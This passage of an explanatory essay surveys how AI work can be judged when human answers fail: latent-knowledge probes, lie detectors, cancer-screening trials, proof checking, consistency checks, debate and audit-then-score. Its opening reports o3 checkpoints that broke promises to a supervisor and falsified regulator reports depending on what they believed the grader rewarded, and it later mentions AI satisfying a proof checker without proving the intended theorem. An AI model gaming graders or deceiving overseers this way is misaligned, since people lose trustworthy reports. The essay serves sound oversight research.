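2. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. To check the method, the team trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it did not show the version trained to please users favouring them over the grader.

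The team then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The first tests used choices of programming style that don't affect how well a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Results for conflicts between two of the other parties changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at remembering the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

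Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents say | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

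The late checkpoint looks much more honest than the early one if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest if it believes the opposite. Anyone who tested it only under the first belief would conclude that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also described dilemmas much like the one in the test, which may have made the model unusually attentive to what the grader would reward. The grader is also an automated process, while a human simulator predicts what a person will believe. Still, the study shows that training on scores can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the scorer. If people give the scores, the same tendency would push the model toward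 whatever they approve of, including work with faults they can't see.

### Might a model learn the truth anyway?

A sceptic can reply that training may produce the direct translator without special effort. A large language model has probably already learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, because doing so helps it predict text. The human labels then only have to show the model which existing distinction to use, much as weak labels seemed to do when small models supervised large ones. A human simulator would instead need a detailed model of what its judges overlook.

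Researchers study this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether a statement is true. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Even then, their best probe largely tracked the correct answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it was trained on.

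More recent results seem to support the sceptic even more strongly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight models on 80 puzzles whose correct answers contradict common sense, such as one about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, while probes found the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a calculation more than 90% of the time, even when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers caution that the probes may be refining partial information instead of reading a finished answer.

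Some of this hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a very small model could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already did so with an AUC of 0.89. "Yes" scored higher even for invalid conclusions, but by a smaller margin. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without looking inside the model. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports harder cases, in which a model ranks the right answer first internally but almost never produces it, even after many attempts.

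For the diamond, what a model represents internally while saying something false matters more. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe scaled so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak in character raised the score of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, so the model said different things with little change in its probe scores. Training that made the same model broadly malicious raised the score of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. A probe can't be relied on to stay accurate through every kind of training.

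Probes can also learn to detect the wrong property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier probes respond to whether an answer is likely or follows instructions, because true answers usually have these properties. One test asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to choose between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on such questions, and the exception gave reversed answers on another test.

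The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.976 when Llama 3.3 was playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters. This is good evidence that current models still represent ordinary facts when they state the opposite. Other confusions probably remain, since one of the earlier probes, tested on a newer model, scored almost perfectly on the tests for likelihood and instruction-following but only 0.171 on the characters' statements.

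None of these experiments reproduces the perfect fake. The researchers had correct answers to the questions, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded any question on which the model's ordinary answer disagreed with the accepted facts. A probe for what well-informed people believe would therefore have done as well as a probe for what the model had worked out for itself. The harder questions that Mallen and colleagues used come closer, but a question can be hard without the evidence misleading people.

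A better test would need questions that people get confidently wrong, that the model has enough information to answer correctly, and whose answers researchers can check independently. Researchers could train a probe on radiologists' labels, then test it on scans where biopsies had proved the radiologists wrong. If the probe's outputs matched the biopsies, the sceptic would have direct evidence for the direct translator. If the probe repeated the radiologists' mistakes on scans that other probes classified correctly, it would be behaving like a human simulator.

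## What can replace the human answer when no human can give it?

A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong even if no one reads X-rays better than the radiologist. Some other tasks have checks that don't use a human answer as the standard. Later events may settle the question, a computer may be able to verify a formal proof, or a system's answers may contradict one another. Where none of these is enough, people may still be able to judge, with help, what they couldn't judge alone.

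### Waiting to see what happens

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening by counting cancers, not by measuring how often the AI agreed with radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system sorted mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

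The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports that the radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
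|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than two radiologists. It would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly passed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credits the AI with the 12% reduction, which is too strong because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

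The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% with AI. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.21. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light after the two years of follow-up, or never.

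Finding a dangerous cancer years early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble, which is called overdiagnosis, puts her through treatment for nothing. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* explains that overdiagnosis inflates the number of cancers diagnosed, which distorts measures that divide by that number, such as sensitivity. Dividing by the number of women in each group avoids this. The interval cancer rate does so and is therefore the more trustworthy measure here, but the two groups may not really differ on it.

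Another Swedish trial tested an AI system that contradicted the radiologists. In *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, Gudmundsson (2026) reports that the system examined the mammograms of 59,810 women whose results had been normal and flagged 4,555 of them as likely to have a hidden cancer. Of these, 1,315 joined a randomised trial that offered half of them an extra MRI scan. A cancer counted as detected late if it was found between screenings, was invasive and over 15 millimetres, or had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, late detection fell from 26 to 5 per 1,000 women. Among women the AI had rated as low risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

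If radiologists' readings had defined the right answer, all 4,555 flags would have counted as errors. The outcomes show that the flagged women were at higher risk. They don't yet show that fewer women will die. The numbers are also small, roughly 17 women against 3 if the two groups were about equal in size.

### What outcomes cost

A Go program gets the result as soon as the game ends, but MASAI, a trial of AI in mammography screening, published its interval cancer rates nearly five years after the first participant joined. A hospital that buys screening software now may well get a different version from the one in the trial. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

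Rare outcomes require very large trials. If AI support truly reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail. A company doesn't learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Records of such decisions therefore contain outcomes only for the people whom a judge released or a company hired.

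People also have to interpret the outcomes. The reader may have overlooked an interval cancer, or it may have grown after the screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the images from 46 interval cancers and decided that 8 were clear misses and 19 had not been visible at all. The other 19 had shown slight signs, and the radiologists had to judge whether those signs should have raised suspicion. Any claim about who made a mistake depends on these judgements, although the count of cancers does not. People also have to choose which outcome to measure and what margin to accept. The MASAI researchers could not work out from a count of cancers that 20% worse was the right limit, or how many unnecessary treatments one early detection is worth.

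### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians can check an answer without waiting for events. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

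f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5² = 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together.

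This matters because such a polynomial describes the probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about its input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, and stop when the remaining bits hardly matter. If an influential bit always exists, the ordinary computer doesn't have to read many bits, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

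PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through the argument. Four of those experts wrote a simplified account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), with help from Anthropic's public models. They explain why the theorem is true and how it connects to earlier work, which the Lean certificate can't do.

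When experts' opinions are the only answer available, a correct result can be marked wrong. An example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. With the school method the exponent is 3, so doubling n means eight times the work. In November, OpenAI published a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, so for very large matrices, doubling n means about 4.8 times the work with the best possible method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that ω was 2, so an answer key based on their opinion would have marked 9/4 as wrong.

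### Does the theorem say what people meant?

A certificate applies only to the formal statement, which can differ from what people meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses such a subtraction may be true for a reason its reader doesn't expect. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, any property holds for every even prime greater than 10, because there are no such primes.

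People must therefore read the statement and all the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second without stopping would take about 200 days.

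It also matters which parts of a paper the code covers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the code for the matrix result from scratch, and two separate checkers accepted it. The auditors also found that the Lean code for a second result, a limit on how efficiently certain networks can test whether all items in a list are different, did not cover general Boolean circuits, and they formalised the missing link themselves.

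Using two checkers guards against a bug in one of them. Lean has had such a bug, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The post advises people to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because AI systems may look for ways to satisfy the checker without proving the intended theorem. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

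A verified proof may still be nearly useless to a reader. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which tasks computers can solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but almost nobody understood it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for many years, said it read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics".

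Proof checking works well because mathematicians already agree on what a polynomial or a matrix is. A car can't use it to determine whether a shape in the road is a pedestrian, because nobody has managed to write "this shape is a pedestrian" in a formal language.

### Finding errors without knowing the answers

If a forecaster says that Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Nobody needs to know anything about football to see this. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn the idea into a general test of a model f:

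P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

P is a relation between inputs, and people can verify that it holds. Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. In the football example, P is that winning the tournament requires getting through the group stage, and Q is that the probability of getting through the group stage is at least as high as the probability of winning. A single violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

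They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Four rules should leave its rating unchanged:

- Board transformations: if there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.
- Recommended moves: playing the move that Leela considers best shouldn't change its estimate of the result.
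- Forced moves: if only one move is legal, playing it shouldn't change the estimate either.
- Position mirroring: swapping the two players' positions gives the same game with the colours reversed.

| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
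| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Leela's own recommended move, the estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

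Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
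| Some quantities can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row makes the violations look worse than they are. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold for a strong violation. For example, if a model assigns A and B a 50% chance each, but puts P(A given B) at 60% and P(B given A) at 50%, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.25, which is enough to count as one.

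In one legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then decided again after the researchers made their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. In another test, a different model predicted whether cases involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation".

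All these models are very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method still applies, but a good result is much less informative than a bad one. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would satisfy all four chess rules. A forecaster that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the negation, rewording and Bayes' rule checks. A human simulator, which reports what its judges would believe instead of what it has worked out, could also pass if those beliefs were consistent.

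Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model trained to pass known checks could therefore score well on them and still contradict itself elsewhere.

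The rules depend on human judgement too. Someone has to confirm that two questions mean the same thing, or that one criminal record is worse than another. Even a rule that sounds certain can be wrong. One of the tests assumes that the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, but it did in 1989, when officials annulled Ben Johnson's 9.83 seconds for doping and 9.92 became the record.

### Helping people to judge

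Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The assumption is less safe when the judge has to confirm that something is absent. To be sure that a large program has no security hole, a reviewer may have to understand it as well as its author does.

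Decomposition breaks a task into parts that a person can check one at a time, but small errors add up. If a judge has a 98% chance of being right about each of 50 parts, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all 50 is only 36% (0.98⁵⁰). The whole can also mislead even when every part is correct, as when a report leaves out the studies that disagree with it.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic fact-checkers on 621 claims from long research reports written by AI. Two of them, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT, split a text into single facts and look for evidence on each. They classified 55.9% and 55.0% of the claims correctly. About 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have done slightly better. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% with the same language model, but it read the whole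 report for context and asked follow-up questions about each document it found. Checking single facts clearly wasn't enough, but the comparison doesn't prove that splitting was the problem, because part of DeepFact-Eval's lead comes from reading more than search snippets.

In critique, an assistant points out possible faults and leaves the decision to someone else. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, asked whether a critic can help a model that is better at the task. The stronger model answers, the weaker one comments, and the stronger one revises. The weaker model solved 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself, and its comments raised the stronger model's score on them from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. The stronger model's score also rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

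Much of the last gain may come from getting a second try, because the score on the same test was still 68.3% when the researchers reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Bad comments did hurt on the science questions. Given four attempts, the model got at least one right on 74.8% of questions without comments and on 68.2% with the worst ones.

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model on useful comments. They identified these by checking whether the revised answer was correct, which requires an answer key. So the training method, as tested, isn't yet a way to supervise a model on questions nobody can answer.

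In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The judge doesn't have to check everything, because each side has a reason to attack the other's weakest point. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. If the opponent can identify which half contains the mistake, and keep narrowing it down by half, ten rounds are enough to isolate a single step, which the judge may be able to check.

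Debate depends on the opponent finding the mistake and on the judge getting the last step right. Two models trained on similar data may share a misconception, and then neither will raise it. Some bad arguments contain many slightly doubtful steps rather than a single faulty one. A judge may also prefer the more persuasive speaker.

### Letting a model contest the answer key

Huang and colleagues measured how accurate judges are with and without help. PhD-level specialists each proposed research questions in their own field, and AI systems wrote reports on those questions. The specialists then chose the reports they felt most confident about and checked claims from them. Of the 621 claims, 143 had known answers. The researchers had planted an error in each of 120 of these, and the other 23 were correct.

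Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. They then saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons wherever it disagreed with them, and could change their minds. The published percentages for the first round correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Specialist alone | Agent | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
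| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 115 |

With the agent's help, the specialists judged 80.4% of the claims correctly. This was better than they had done alone and better than the agent alone, which judged 72.7% correctly. The specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, but it misled them on 4 of the 23 claims where they had been right and it was wrong. The first round corrected none of the claims that both had gotten wrong. Two more rounds with better agents raised accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

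Most of the test claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The 60.8% mainly shows how often specialists overlook errors, not how accurate they are on ordinary claims. The comparison also doesn't separate the agents' help from the benefit of looking at the same claims again.

The procedure is called audit-then-score, and it changes how a test treats disagreement:

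1. A model answers the test questions.
2. Where its answer differs from the key, it may submit evidence that the key is wrong.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons stored for the current answer.
4. If the new evidence is stronger, the auditor changes the key.
5. The model then gets its score, based on the revised key.

This addresses the problem of a faulty key penalising a better system. In the earlier example, where the key had 100 wrong answers out of 1,000, System A had a true accuracy of 96% but scored 88%. It would contest the 90 questions where it was right and the key was wrong, and the 30 where it was wrong and the key was right. If auditors accepted 80% of the valid challenges and 17% of the invalid ones, as the specialists did in the first round, System A would gain credit for 72 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones, raising its score to about 96%.

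Building the test took over 400 hours of expert work. The first round of checking used about two thirds of the experts' time, and later rounds took less time because there were fewer disagreements. Auditing a random quarter of the disputes gave a final accuracy of 76.2%, while auditing three quarters gave 89.5%, close to the result of auditing all of them.

A wrong answer that no model contests stays in the key. A model that argues well can also get its own mistakes into the key, and later models will lose points for disagreeing with them. DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in the second and third rounds and then came first on the revised test, which is a reason to treat its lead cautiously. Huang and colleagues recognise that the key may drift towards the habits of the models that contest it. They plan a new expert audit whenever changes affect more than 5% of the answers, with AI agents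 doing most of the auditing in between. The auditors judge claims against published research, so the method can't correct an error that the whole literature shares.

### When there is nothing behind the human answer

None of these methods can establish whether a joke is offensive or which of two poems is better. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help, because the outcome is whether people take offence or enjoy the poem, which is again a human answer. A proof can establish which reply wins under a given voting rule, but not that developers should use that rule. A consistency check might reveal that someone condemned a joke from one comedian and excused the same joke from another, but it can't show which of the two judgements to change.

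An assistant can still improve such judgements where they rest on facts. A moderator may not know that a harmless-looking word is a slur in another country, and may change their verdict when the assistant tells them. The moderator still decides how much this matters.

It is much harder to tell whether the assistant has informed someone or only persuaded them. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the rest, so they could count how often an agent misled a specialist. This method can't be used to judge whether a poem is good, because there is no known answer to check against. Developers can instead record people's verdicts before and after the help, and give different people assistants that argue for opposite conclusions. If people mostly end up agreeing with the assistant they were given, a system trained on their verdicts will learn the assistants' opinions instead of people's.
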